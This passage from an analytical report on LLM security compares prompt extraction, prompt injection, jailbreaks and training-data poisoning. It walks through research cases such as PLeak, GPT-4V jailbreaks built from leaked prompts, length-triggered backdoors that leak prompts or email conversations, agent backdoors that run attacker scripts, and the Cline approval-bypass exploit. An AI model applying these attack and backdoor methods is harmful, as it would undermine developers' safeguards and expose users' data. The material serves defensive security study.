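where Pr is the probability that the model produces the next token of the prompt, p_i, after reading the prompt and the query and repeating all the tokens before it. The first sum runs over the practice prompts and the second over the tokens of each. L is small only if the model is likely to get every token right in turn, which is a severe requirement. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right would reproduce a 500-token prompt in full less than 1% of the time. PLeak makes the search manageable by aiming first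 at the opening few tokens and then at longer and longer stretches. A program searching for a jailbreak has an easier target, since a harmful answer can take many forms.

On 50 real applications on Poe, PLeak recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, compared with 18% for existing jailbreak programs and 20% for handwritten queries. The researchers had themselves adapted the jailbreak programs to target prompts, so a specialist might have got better results from them. Handwritten queries did far better in the later test of 1,200 applications, but that test didn't require an exact copy.

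### How model makers report the three

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card had separate tests for jailbreaks, the instruction hierarchy (including prompt extraction), and injections hidden in web pages, tool outputs and code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also has separate sections for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) separates these two but gives no separate score for extraction in its robustness tests. It reports a single figure, 99.99% resistance, for direct injections, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. If OpenAI still counts extraction as direct injection, as it did for GPT-5, a reader can't tell how much of the test it makes up. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

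These are averages per query, so they understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The security company Gray Swan therefore also estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts at an indirect injection would succeed. Its estimates were 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyberattack tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between 91.5% and 99.99% means that a developer can't use a model's jailbreak score to judge how well it keeps a secret. It doesn't prove that Astra is easier to jailbreak than to inject, because the two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty.

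*Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, by the security vendor Penligent, reports that Anthropic has said merely getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk under its jailbreak framework, and has pointed out that it publishes system prompts itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and within hours a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted a file of about 269 kilobytes that he described as its system prompt. The file was much longer than the prompt Anthropic publishes and included rules for memory, search and connected tools.

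Penligent found no public evidence that anyone had got into Anthropic's servers or obtained the model's weights or users' conversations, although several reports said that someone had "hacked" the model. The leaked prompt may be useful to someone planning an attack on Claude's tools, but posting it didn't make Claude answer any request it would otherwise have refused.

### Jailbreak techniques that extract prompts

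Prompt extraction and jailbreaks have different goals, but an attacker can often use the same techniques for both. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), participants attacked a model in nine tasks, which included producing harmful content, revealing a secret word and revealing the system prompt. They used one technique, presenting a request as part of something innocent, in at least one successful attack on every task. The "Do Anything Now" prompt, which tells the model to act as a character without restrictions, succeeded at least once on every task where participants tried it, including extraction. Excluding one unusually easy task, it worked in 31.8% of attempts.

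Such techniques weaken the model's tendency to follow a rule, largely regardless of whether the rule protects the public from a weapon or protects a shop from an awkward disclosure. The study counts extraction as one objective of a jailbreak. That usage is defensible, but it makes a leaked prompt sound like a failure of safety training.

Das and colleagues also borrowed from jailbreaks. Their third attack modifies the sandwich attack, which hides a harmful request among harmless questions in several languages. The original recovered no prompts exactly from either of the two models they give figures for. This may be partly because the model also answers the harmless questions, and the exact-match score rejects any extra text. The modified version also asks the model to return only the prompt.

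Other extractions rely little on jailbreaking. In *Just Ask* (2026), an AI agent posed as a researcher and asked GPT-5.2-codex, OpenAI's programming model, how such systems are designed. After 11 turns, the model produced a template that it presented as fictional but that, according to the paper, mirrors the structure of the real prompt. None of the questions asked for anything harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would have been unlikely to block them.

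### The GPT-4V case

A leaked prompt can also help someone write a jailbreak. In the standard example, Wu and colleagues tried to get GPT-4V to name the people in 100 photographs of celebrities. They first extracted its system prompt, using a method that they say worked 72% of the time. They then asked GPT-4 to find weaknesses in the prompt and turn it into a jailbreak. When an attempt failed, they gave GPT-4 the refusal and asked for a stronger version.

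Neither plain requests nor two standard jailbreak tricks used together got any names. The jailbreaks made from the system prompt got a name for 59% of the photographs, and for 99% after the researchers edited them by hand. The automatic version hardly worked in other languages (5% in Chinese and 0% in Thai), but hand editing raised these figures to 82% and 54%.

To test whether the leaked prompt mattered, the researchers repeated the process without it and allowed two rounds of revision. With the prompt, the process had produced a working jailbreak in 12% of cases after one round and 27% after two, though the paper elsewhere gives the second figure as 39%. Without the prompt, it produced none. This is evidence that the leak helped GPT-4 write jailbreaks quickly, but it doesn't show that the leak was necessary, since the process might have succeeded with more rounds.

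The 99% figure is much weaker evidence of the leak's effect, because the hand editing added an invented scenario and the researchers report no test of that scenario without the leaked prompt. Their printed example of an edited jailbreak contains nothing recognisable from a system prompt.

They also found that a paraphrase of the system prompt could serve as the starting point, so an attacker with this purpose doesn't need the exact copy that Hui and colleagues sought.

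All of these tests took place before 20 October 2023, and both models and their protection have changed a great deal since. OpenAI now trains its models against automated attackers, and half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. But those tests don't compare attackers who have read the system prompt with attackers who haven't, so we can't tell from them whether the advantage that Wu and colleagues measured has shrunk as jailbreaks have become less successful overall.

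Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of the Claude apps, which is indirect evidence that reading a prompt is not enough to jailbreak a model. If it were, the company would have had to stop publishing them. Jailbreakers keep trying, and one claimed success soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

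### Why a leak alone doesn't bypass safety training

Write S for the hidden context, Q for the user's message, R for the reply and w for the model's weights. For any S and Q, the model gives each possible reply a probability,

P_w(R | S, Q).

Safety training adjusts the model's weights to make harmful replies unlikely. Extraction reveals the system prompt to the attacker but changes neither the prompt nor the weights, whereas training-data poisoning changes the weights. If the attacker sends the same message in a new conversation after the leak, a harmful reply is exactly as likely as before. The leak can help only by leading the attacker to write a better message, as it did in the GPT-4V case.

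Within the same conversation, though, a leak may make the model more likely to comply with another request it would otherwise refuse, because its reply becomes part of the history it processes on the next turn. A new conversation starts without that history.

According to Penligent, separate classifiers also protect Fable. These programs look for dangerous requests and intervene independently of the main model, so someone who knows the full system prompt still has to get past them.

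How useful a better Q is depends on what the attacker wants. The refund paragraph is useful to someone who wants an undeserved refund, but it doesn't help someone who wants Alder's assistant to explain how to make a firebomb, because the assistant's refusal to do that doesn't come from that paragraph.

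## How does prompt extraction differ from training-data poisoning?

Prompt extraction reveals an application's configuration. Like a jailbreak, it targets a finished model without changing its weights. Training-data poisoning alters the model earlier, during training, and every application that uses the model then gets the altered version.

### How poisoning works

Suppose Alder Outdoor fine-tunes its own assistant, which means training an existing model further on examples of the job it will do. A contractor writes several thousand sample conversations. In a hundred of them, the customer mentions a heron and the assistant pays the refund without asking for a reason. Alder trains on the full set without anyone there reading all of it. The new assistant handles refunds correctly in every test, because no tester mentions a heron. In version B of the shop, where the server pays whatever the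 model requests, anyone who knows to mention a heron gets a refund.

The contractor has planted a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger (here, the heron) is present. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for example by making a model less accurate or more biased for every user.

The method works because training treats every example alike. Write D for the honest examples and D′ for the planted ones, each pairing an input x with a desired output y. Training searches for the weights w that minimise

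Σ_{(x, y) in D ∪ D′} ℓ(f_w(x), y),

where f_w(x) is the model's output and ℓ measures how far it is from y. Nothing in the sum records who wrote an example. The honest conversations contain no herons, so they do little to correct what the planted ones teach, and the planted ones do little to change how the assistant treats other customers.

Attackers can also exploit sources other than contractors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that organisations often collect such examples from crowdworkers or open-source communities and find them hard to vet. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is even more exposed because it uses text from across the public web. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the publisher of a training set may supply a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so an attacker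 can buy some of the domains on the list and change what they contain. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one large collection of captioned images this way at about $60.

### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which made large models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

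The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

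For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, or about one token in 620,000. Their share was about twenty times larger for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

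But gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive such training. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then put each through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine fix, and stated that a certain command goes with a certain kind of file path. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address, so the attacker can change what the command does at any time.

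After all the clean training, the researchers gave the largest model requests containing such a path, with 32 attempts at each, and it issued the command at least once on 92.7% of them. It almost never did so without the trigger, and it scored close to an unpoisoned model on ordinary tasks. The figure would be lower for a single attempt, since an average chance of about 8% per attempt could produce it. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

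This attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish attack. With another trigger, a rare string of characters, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, in single training runs. So 250 documents is not enough for every backdoor. The number needed probably depends on the behaviour, the trigger and later training. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. That is a bad sign for commercial models, which are far larger, but the researchers couldn't afford to train one that size.

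### How the two differ in practice

The two attacks require different access. Under NIST's classification, extraction has the lightest requirement, which is query access, and anyone who can chat with the Alder assistant has that. Poisoning requires control of some training data. To use a backdoor, the attacker has usually also had to get the trigger into the model's input later. Hu and colleagues removed this second requirement by using file paths as triggers, since these can appear in the victim's own work.

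A leaked prompt doesn't much help a poisoner. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the agent's system prompt or tools, and the attack still worked.

A leak of Alder's refund rules mostly affects Alder, but NIST warns that a poisoned foundation model can affect every application developers build on it. A backdoor in the model causes harm only where its trigger appears.

Alder could deal with a leak in an afternoon by replacing the code DMG-3 and cancelling any credentials in the prompt. Most of what readers had learned from the old text would then be out of date. Poisoning is harder to notice, let alone fix. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the fine-tuning set, planted a bias that appeared on one kind of writing task. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across twelve models, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one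 percentage point of the originals.

The surest repair is to remove the poisoned examples and train again from a clean starting point, or to switch to a different model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several defences: screening the data before training, limiting the influence of suspicious examples during training, and afterwards using the model's weights and a small set of clean examples to find and suppress the planted behaviour. If Alder rents its model, it has neither the data nor the weights, so it must rely on the model's maker to retrain the model or apply these defences. The server check in version A would still block an invalid refund, whether the request came from a backdoor or a clever message.

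The evidence is mixed on whether further clean training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal made the model give harmful answers more than 90% of the time when a trigger was present. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated that backdoor. But after preference training, the success rate of the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

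Both groups used preference data from the same public collection, which Anthropic released to train models to be harmless. Training on that data works directly against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but it has little to do with typing commands into a computer. This may explain the different results, though the groups also planted their backdoors at different stages of training. If it does, a developer can't rely on general safety training to remove a backdoor whose purpose nobody has guessed.

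### Poisoning that leaves the weights alone

People also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't involve training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites one called PoisonedRAG, which succeeds more than 90% of the time by planting five documents per target question in the collection that an application searches for answers. The documents enter the model's context but don't change its weights, so deleting the documents ends the attack. A planted page in Alder's returns policy with a false deadline would lead the assistant to repeat a false fact, while a page instructing the assistant to approve every refund would be an indirect prompt injection.

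The same is true of poisoned tool descriptions, which the model also reads as context, and of user-uploaded files. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) explains that text from an uploaded file can override a custom GPT's instructions without altering them.

A tampered system prompt looks more like training-data poisoning, because it affects every user of the application. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) defines this attack formally. The model M and its way of producing answers, f_M, stay fixed. The attacker replaces the original prompt s^t with another, s^p, so that

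f_M(s^p, x) ≠ f_M(s^t, x)

for every message x in some set X. Taken literally, this would also cover a developer's own improvements to the prompt, so the definition needs the condition that the change is malicious. Carrying out the attack requires permission to write to the prompt, whereas extraction only lets someone read it. Restoring the original text undoes the damage.

The term "backdoor" can also refer to malicious instructions and examples inside a system prompt, which *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes as "prompt-induced" backdoors. Replacing the prompt removes these too.

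Some of the confusion comes from official definitions. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with data used for pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding. Embedding turns text into lists of numbers, which applications often use to search documents by meaning. Tampering with a search collection changes which passages the model sees, but doesn't retrain the model. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for data and model poisoning, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and exposure of hidden context.

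A practical way to classify an incident is by what would undo it. If removing a document, a tool description or a line of the prompt restores normal behaviour, the attack was in the context. If the abnormal behaviour persists when the model is used in a new application with a clean context, the cause is more likely to be in the weights. An attack that starts in the context can also reach the weights, because any text planted in this year's chats becomes training data if Alder fine-tunes next year's assistant on them.

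### A backdoor that leaks prompts

Poisoning can also cause a prompt leak. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reveal whatever system prompt it is later given, once the input passes a certain length.

The attacker supplies part of the fine-tuning data. Each poisoned example contains a system prompt, a harmless user message of at least the chosen length, and a reply that copies the system prompt. The researchers paired ten common system prompts at random with suitable messages. Because length is the trigger, the user's message doesn't need to contain strange words or ask for the prompt.

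They then gave the model realistic system prompts that it had not seen in training, with the threshold set at 64 tokens, or a few sentences. It reproduced the prompt exactly in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 95% at 66, and 100% at 67 and 68. The threshold is therefore not exact, and some prompts just below it leak. The model also copied most system prompts made of random characters, which it could hardly have guessed, so it had learned to copy the current prompt rather than recite one of the ten from its training.

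To find out what triggered the backdoor, Wen and colleagues examined a simpler one that made a model mislabel news articles of 90 tokens or more. A language model represents each token's position with a number. The researchers took articles of 30 to 60 tokens and numbered the positions three apart instead of one apart. The model then gave the attacker's label every time, compared with 24.2% of the time under normal numbering, which is about how often that label is correct. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. The trigger is therefore the distance between tokens as the model represents it, rather than the number of tokens.

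Another version, which the user triggers just by continuing the conversation, makes the model write a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker. The model wrote the call correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more, although the longer group had only 32 trials. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a related attack, in which a backdoored assistant sends the attacker's server personal information it has stored about a user.

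In these cases, poisoning causes the leak. If Alder's model had the length backdoor, rewriting the refund rules and changing DMG-3 would help only until the next customer wrote a long message and received the new prompt. The chat logs would contain no extraction attempts, so a filter on incoming questions would have nothing suspicious to block. A filter that compares outgoing replies with the prompt would be more likely to catch the leak, since the model copies the text word for word. To end the leaks, Alder would have to replace or repair the model.

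Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably fix a poisoned model. When Wen and colleagues trained the leaking model further on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, it still revealed its system prompt about 40% of the time. Standard tools for detecting backdoors also did poorly against the news-labelling version. One that deletes odd-looking words left the attack working 90.5% of the time, a second found nothing, and a third worked only when it happened to lengthen its test inputs past the threshold. The researchers note that a defender who suspects a length-based trigger can test for it by sending similar messages of different lengths.

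A backdoor is still an unlikely explanation for a leaked prompt. Ready-made queries work on most applications, so someone who wants one application's prompt has little reason to poison a model first. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants prompts from many applications or expects developers to get better at blocking direct requests.

### The four attacks compared

NIST classifies prompt extraction under privacy and jailbreaks under misuse. It lists injection and poisoning under several categories because attackers can use either for many purposes. The table gives the usual case for each.

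| Attack | Property violated | Stage | Persistence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Confidentiality of the hidden context | Use | The attacker keeps the text, which stays accurate until the developer changes the prompt | Change the rules that matter and replace any exposed credentials |
| Prompt injection | Integrity of the application's behaviour | Use | Lasts while the text is in the context; a planted page works again each time the model reads it | Remove the planted text and reverse any actions it caused |
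| Jailbreak | Limits on misuse, usually set by the model's maker | Use | Usually one conversation, but others can reuse the method until the maker blocks it | Further safety training or better filters |
| Training-data poisoning | Integrity of the model | Training | Stays in the weights for all later users and may survive further training | Remove the poisoned data and retrain, or change models |

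## How does a leaked prompt make a later injection more targeted?

A targeted injection is a prompt injection written for one application using knowledge of its rules, tools or wording, which an attacker can get from a leaked prompt. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to guess which actions the application can take, which of them nobody reviews, and what would make the model refuse. A leak removes some of this guesswork, which helps more when the guesses are hard. In several well-known cases, they were probably easier than later accounts suggest.

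### What different facts save the attacker

An attacker who has an agent's tool schemas can ask for a specific action. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an attack on an AI travel agent that the security company built on Microsoft's platform and filled with invented customers. The agent refused a plain request to list its tools, but a reworded request produced a full list with descriptions. One action edited existing bookings, and the researchers had the agent use it to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Nothing outside the model checked the price field. Because they had the list, the researchers didn't have to discover the action by trial and error. This may not have helped them much, because Tenable had designed the agent to let customers change their dates and guest numbers, and a curious customer might have tried the price too.

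Rules, thresholds and codes show which requests will go through. Anyone who has read Alder Outdoor's prompt knows to ask for less than £200 and to give the reason code DMG-3. A rule can also show what evidence to fake. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, works through an example with Varda, a fictional travel agent whose prompt forbids it to confirm a booking unless there is a successful payment on record. The attacker learns three things:

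- the payment rule, which identifies the condition to fake;
- the schema of the booking tool, which requires a transaction number;
- the layout of a genuine payment record, which the attacker gets by buying something and asking to see the tool's output.

The attacker then looks up a flight and types a false payment record for the right price into the chat, followed by a false reply in which Varda appears to accept it. The model treats this record as the payment its rule requires and books the flight. The airline server also accepts the invented transaction number, because nobody programmed it to check.

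Varda shows clearly how leaked facts can fit together, but not that a real agent would be fooled. Amit works for Akamai, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

An attacker can learn from refusal conditions what to avoid, and sometimes which product to attack. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, extracted the prompts of several coding agents, which are programs that write and run software for a developer. The prompts of Trae and Cline restricted running commands from outside sources, but Cursor's had no such rule. Xie and colleagues say this is why their later attack worked less often on Trae and Cline. Their figures support this mainly for GPT-5, with which the attack succeeded in two of ten attempts each on Trae and Cline, and nine of ten on Cursor. The three agents differed little with the other models.

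In *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), Mindgard, another security company, rejects OWASP's view that a system prompt isn't a secret. It argues more broadly that the prompt's wording is part of how an application enforces its rules, and that nobody can reconstruct every condition and loophole by probing from outside. Cline's prompt, its example, tells the model to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to do something forbidden and otherwise to assume good intent. An attacker who has read this knows that a harmless-sounding purpose may be enough to avoid a refusal.

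The argument is plausible, but it rests on Mindgard's experience of attacking AI products, not on a comparison of attackers with and without the prompt's wording. Attackers can also find refusal conditions fairly easily by trial. In one test, Mindgard tried two arrangements of planted instructions, and Cline objected to one but followed the other.

### Can planted text imitate the developer?

A leaked prompt also shows how the developer writes, including the headings, tags and stock phrases. Xie and colleagues copied each agent's native format into their planted text, expecting this to make it more consistent with the model's real instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a reason such imitation might work.

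Tags, the markers in a model's input, also label text from tools, which developers train the model to treat only as information. To find out which role a model actually assigns to a passage, Ye and colleagues placed identical text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. Only the tags varied, so the probe could learn nothing else. They then put real user messages inside the tags for tool output. In four open models, the probes still rated the text as 76% to 88% user and at most 20% tool. The models apparently assigned the role more by the text's style than by its tag.

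This affects whether attacks succeed. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command stayed the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the researchers varied the text around it, using 212 different framings. Some framings stated outright that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of attempts that the probe rated least like user text and 70% in the group it rated most like user text. A regression that allowed for the role each framing claimed gave

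log-odds of success = constant + 6.01 × U,

where U is the probe's user rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 in U therefore went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. All of these attempts used one small model, gpt-oss-20b.

In another experiment, the attackers added forged reasoning in the style of a model's internal reasoning. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the forgeries in a neutral style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

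These results support the idea that imitation gives planted text more authority, but they don't show that an attacker needs a leaked system prompt to write such text. The forgeries imitated users and the model's own reasoning, and an attacker can learn both styles without seeing any application's prompt.

For system text in particular, position seems to matter more than appearance. Ye and colleagues inserted a genuine system prompt, with its correct tags, about 100 tokens into a conversation. The probe's system score for it was only about 5%, compared with nearly 100% for untagged text at the start. A planted product review reaches Alder's assistant well after the start, so writing it in the developer's style may not make the model treat it as the developer's text.

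Small personal details may help an attacker a little. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that knowing the names of the user and the model raised an attack's success by 4.1%, while guessing them wrong lowered it slightly.

### The arithmetic at Alder Outdoor

Suppose somebody wants the Alder assistant to refund a tent that was never damaged. The shop is running version B, with no server check. All the probabilities that follow are invented. Without the prompt, an attempt names the right action with probability a = 0.25, the right reason code with probability c = 0.02 and an amount under the limit with probability m = 0.5. The model complies with a correct request with probability r = 0.2. If these are independent, the chance of success per attempt is

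P = a × c × m × r = 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0005.

Without the prompt, an attacker's chance of success per attempt, P, is 0.0005, so the average number of attempts needed is 1/P, or 2,000. Someone who has the prompt gets the action, the code and the amount right every time, which raises P to 0.2 and lowers the average to five attempts.

| What the attacker has learned | Success per attempt | Average attempts |
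|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| The £200 limit | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| The refund tool | 0.002 | 500 |
| The limit and the tool | 0.004 | 250 |
| The code DMG-3 | 0.025 | 40 |
| All three | 0.2 | 5 |

An attacker who extracts only the five-character code is much better off than one who extracts everything else in the prompt, because the code is arbitrary.

This model of the attack may overstate the leak's effect because it assumes that the attacker has to supply the code. The assistant also has the system prompt, so when an honest customer reports a broken tent pole, it picks the refund tool and fills in DMG-3. It may well do the same for a false claim. An attacker without the prompt would then only need to keep the amount under the limit and get the assistant to comply. The chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which means ten attempts on average instead of the five needed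 with the prompt. The leak therefore cuts the average number of attempts by a factor of 400 if the attacker must state every detail, but by a factor of two if the assistant fills in the tool and code.

Feedback also reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. If the assistant's replies always showed which detail was wrong, the attacker could work out the details one at a time, in about 60 attempts instead of 2,000.

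The number of attempts matters more in some attacks than in others. A customer who sends 2,000 refund requests will probably attract more attention than one who sends five. Getting the details right in advance matters more with an indirect injection, such as a planted product review, because the attacker may have to wait for the assistant to retrieve the text and may never learn why it failed. Attackers who can obtain the same product can also rehearse on their own copy, where nobody is monitoring failed attempts.

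In version A, the server rejects an unjustified refund however well the attacker writes the request. P is then also multiplied by the chance that the server approves the payment, which is zero, so P is zero whether or not the attacker has read the prompt.

### Getting the same facts by asking

An attacker may not need to extract the system prompt. Akamai asked AI assistants on more than 170 public websites what they could do, what they weren't allowed to do, whether they searched a knowledge base and whether they could take actions through other systems. The researchers, who call this reconnaissance, asked single, direct questions and did not attempt injection or prompt extraction.

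| Subject of the question | Share of questions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 85% |
| Knowledge base | 54% |
| Tools or actions | 45% |
| Forbidden requests | 40% |

A question mostly counted as a success if the assistant answered it at all, so the percentages look more alarming than they are. Only 24% of the assistants that answered the tools question said they had tools, which is about 11% of those asked. Asking whether the assistant had access to confidential data "succeeded" in 73% of attempts, but every answer was a denial. The knowledge-base figure is more reliable because all of those answers were admissions.

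The answers may also be wrong. Akamai found that some assistants implausibly denied having access to private data they would have needed for the jobs they described. A model that gives wrong answers about its data can also give wrong answers about its tools. Telling customers what it can do is also part of a shop chatbot's job, so much of the 85% is ordinary service. Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a determined attacker would ask better questions, which seems fair for the amount disclosed. But Akamai didn't test whether any of the answers made a later attack more likely to succeed.

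OWASP's 2026 list of risks reflects a similar concern by widening its entry on leaked system prompts into Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool schemas, permissions, refusal mechanisms and workflow rules (Meiri, 2026, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*). Meiri, who also works for Akamai, says such details can turn a generic attack into a highly targeted one. The wider entry makes sense even if one doubts the vendor's figures, because an attacker can use a tool's name equally well whether it came from the system prompt or from the model's reply to an ordinary question.

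The survey also helps in judging how much a leak reveals. If an assistant will tell any customer that it can issue refunds, an attacker doesn't need a leaked prompt to learn that, but the prompt still reveals the code.

### Attacks that followed a leak

Yang and colleagues cite two public incidents as evidence that leaked prompts lead to worse attacks. The original reports support this only in part.

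*Hijacking Windsurf*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how a researcher attacked Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. He always looks at a new product's system prompt first, searching for tools that an injection could use. In Windsurf's prompt he noticed `read_url_content`, a tool that fetches web pages and ran without the user's approval. Because a web address can carry data, the tool can also send information out. The researcher planted instructions in a source file, and when a developer asked the agent to analyse the file, the agent sent secrets from the developer's machine to an outside server. He reported the problem to Windsurf in May 2025 and published it three months later, when it was still unfixed.

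The leak revealed the tool's name and purpose, which helped the researcher find the flaw, but the attack itself probably didn't need them. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes another attack through the same tool, which Tenable reported to Windsurf in July. Its planted text uses the plainer name "Read Page", which the model evidently matched to the right tool, and the advisory mentions no leaked prompt. Anyone who had used Windsurf to read a web page could have noticed that it did so without requiring approval.

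The other incident involves a flaw in EmailGPT, an assistant for writing emails in Gmail, catalogued as CVE-2024-5184. Alshehri (2024), in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, reports that a malicious user could take over the service with a direct injection and make it leak its system prompt "and/or execute unwanted prompts". The official record, NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail*, uses the same words. Neither of these results depends on the other. Synopsys, Alshehri's employer, lists harms including lost intellectual property and the bill for repeated requests to a paid model. An attacker could run up that bill without reading the system prompt, so this case is not evidence that a leak leads to a targeted injection.

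Xie and colleagues come much closer, because they set out to extract prompts and then use them to attack six coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae). The attacker first installs their own copy of the agent and connects it to a tool they built, which has a parameter for the system prompt. The agent often fills it in, as it would any other parameter. Every copy of the product has the same prompt, so the attacker now knows the prompt in a victim's copy.

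In the second stage, the victim connects their agent to a malicious tool. The tool's description is written to get the agent to call it, and the tool's reply contains an instruction to run a command that downloads and executes a program. The researchers used the leaked prompt to name the agent's command tool correctly, match its format and avoid phrases that made the agent refuse. They tested each combination of agent and model up to ten times, each time asking the agent for a harmless maze game. On the older versions of the products, the attack succeeded in at least 80% of tests for 15 of the 25 combinations.

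Xie and colleagues call prompt extraction a prerequisite in their case studies of Cursor and Claude Code. But they report no trial of the same attack without the leaked facts, so it's unclear from their results what those facts contributed. The tailoring was fairly light, since all six agents got the same template with a different tool name, some rephrasing and small formatting changes.

Another comparison in the paper suggests the leaked facts were far from enough. When the researchers put the same content only in the tool's description, not in its reply, the attack failed every time on 18 of the 25 combinations. The large improvement from using the reply therefore came from where the agent read the content.

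The Cursor results also show that choosing a model that resists prompt extraction may not protect a product that runs on several models. No method extracted any of Cursor's prompt when Cursor ran on GPT-5, yet the later attack on that same setup succeeded nine times in ten. Almost all of the prompt had already been extracted through other models, and the attackers presumably used that copy.

Mindgard's attack on Cline depended more directly on a detail in the prompt. Cline's command tool has a parameter, `requires_approval`, which the model sets to true when a command looks risky, so that the program asks the user first. Mindgard planted a file of project rules that told the model to set it to false every time, and Cline then ran a risky command without asking. It would be hard to guess that the model makes this decision by setting a single parameter. Mindgard needed to know this but didn't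 have to extract the prompt, because Cline is open source and anybody can read its prompt online. The exact name of the tool didn't matter, since Mindgard's planted text got it slightly wrong and the attack still worked.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes the most recent case, in which the French security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all of them failed. The testers then asked for answers in a raw data format instead, and the second such attempt worked. Over more than two hundred attempts, they obtained the names of the assistant's internal agents, its tools and their arguments, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff, but the system prompt never leaked.

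Those are the parts of the hidden context that a targeted injection could use. The tool arguments show what a valid request looks like, and an attacker who can see the classifier's output could test drafts until one passes. But El Yadini's six steps all gather information, and none uses it in a second attack. If a developer's tests show only that the system prompt is safe, the application could still have leaked everything of practical value to an attacker.

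### When a leak matters

A leak increases the danger of a later injection only if three conditions hold together. The leaked fact must be one that the attacker couldn't easily guess or look up. Untrusted text must be able to reach the model. And the model must be able to do something consequential that nothing else checks. A simple formula shows how they combine. The expected extra loss per attempt is

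e × (q₁ − q₀) × s × L.

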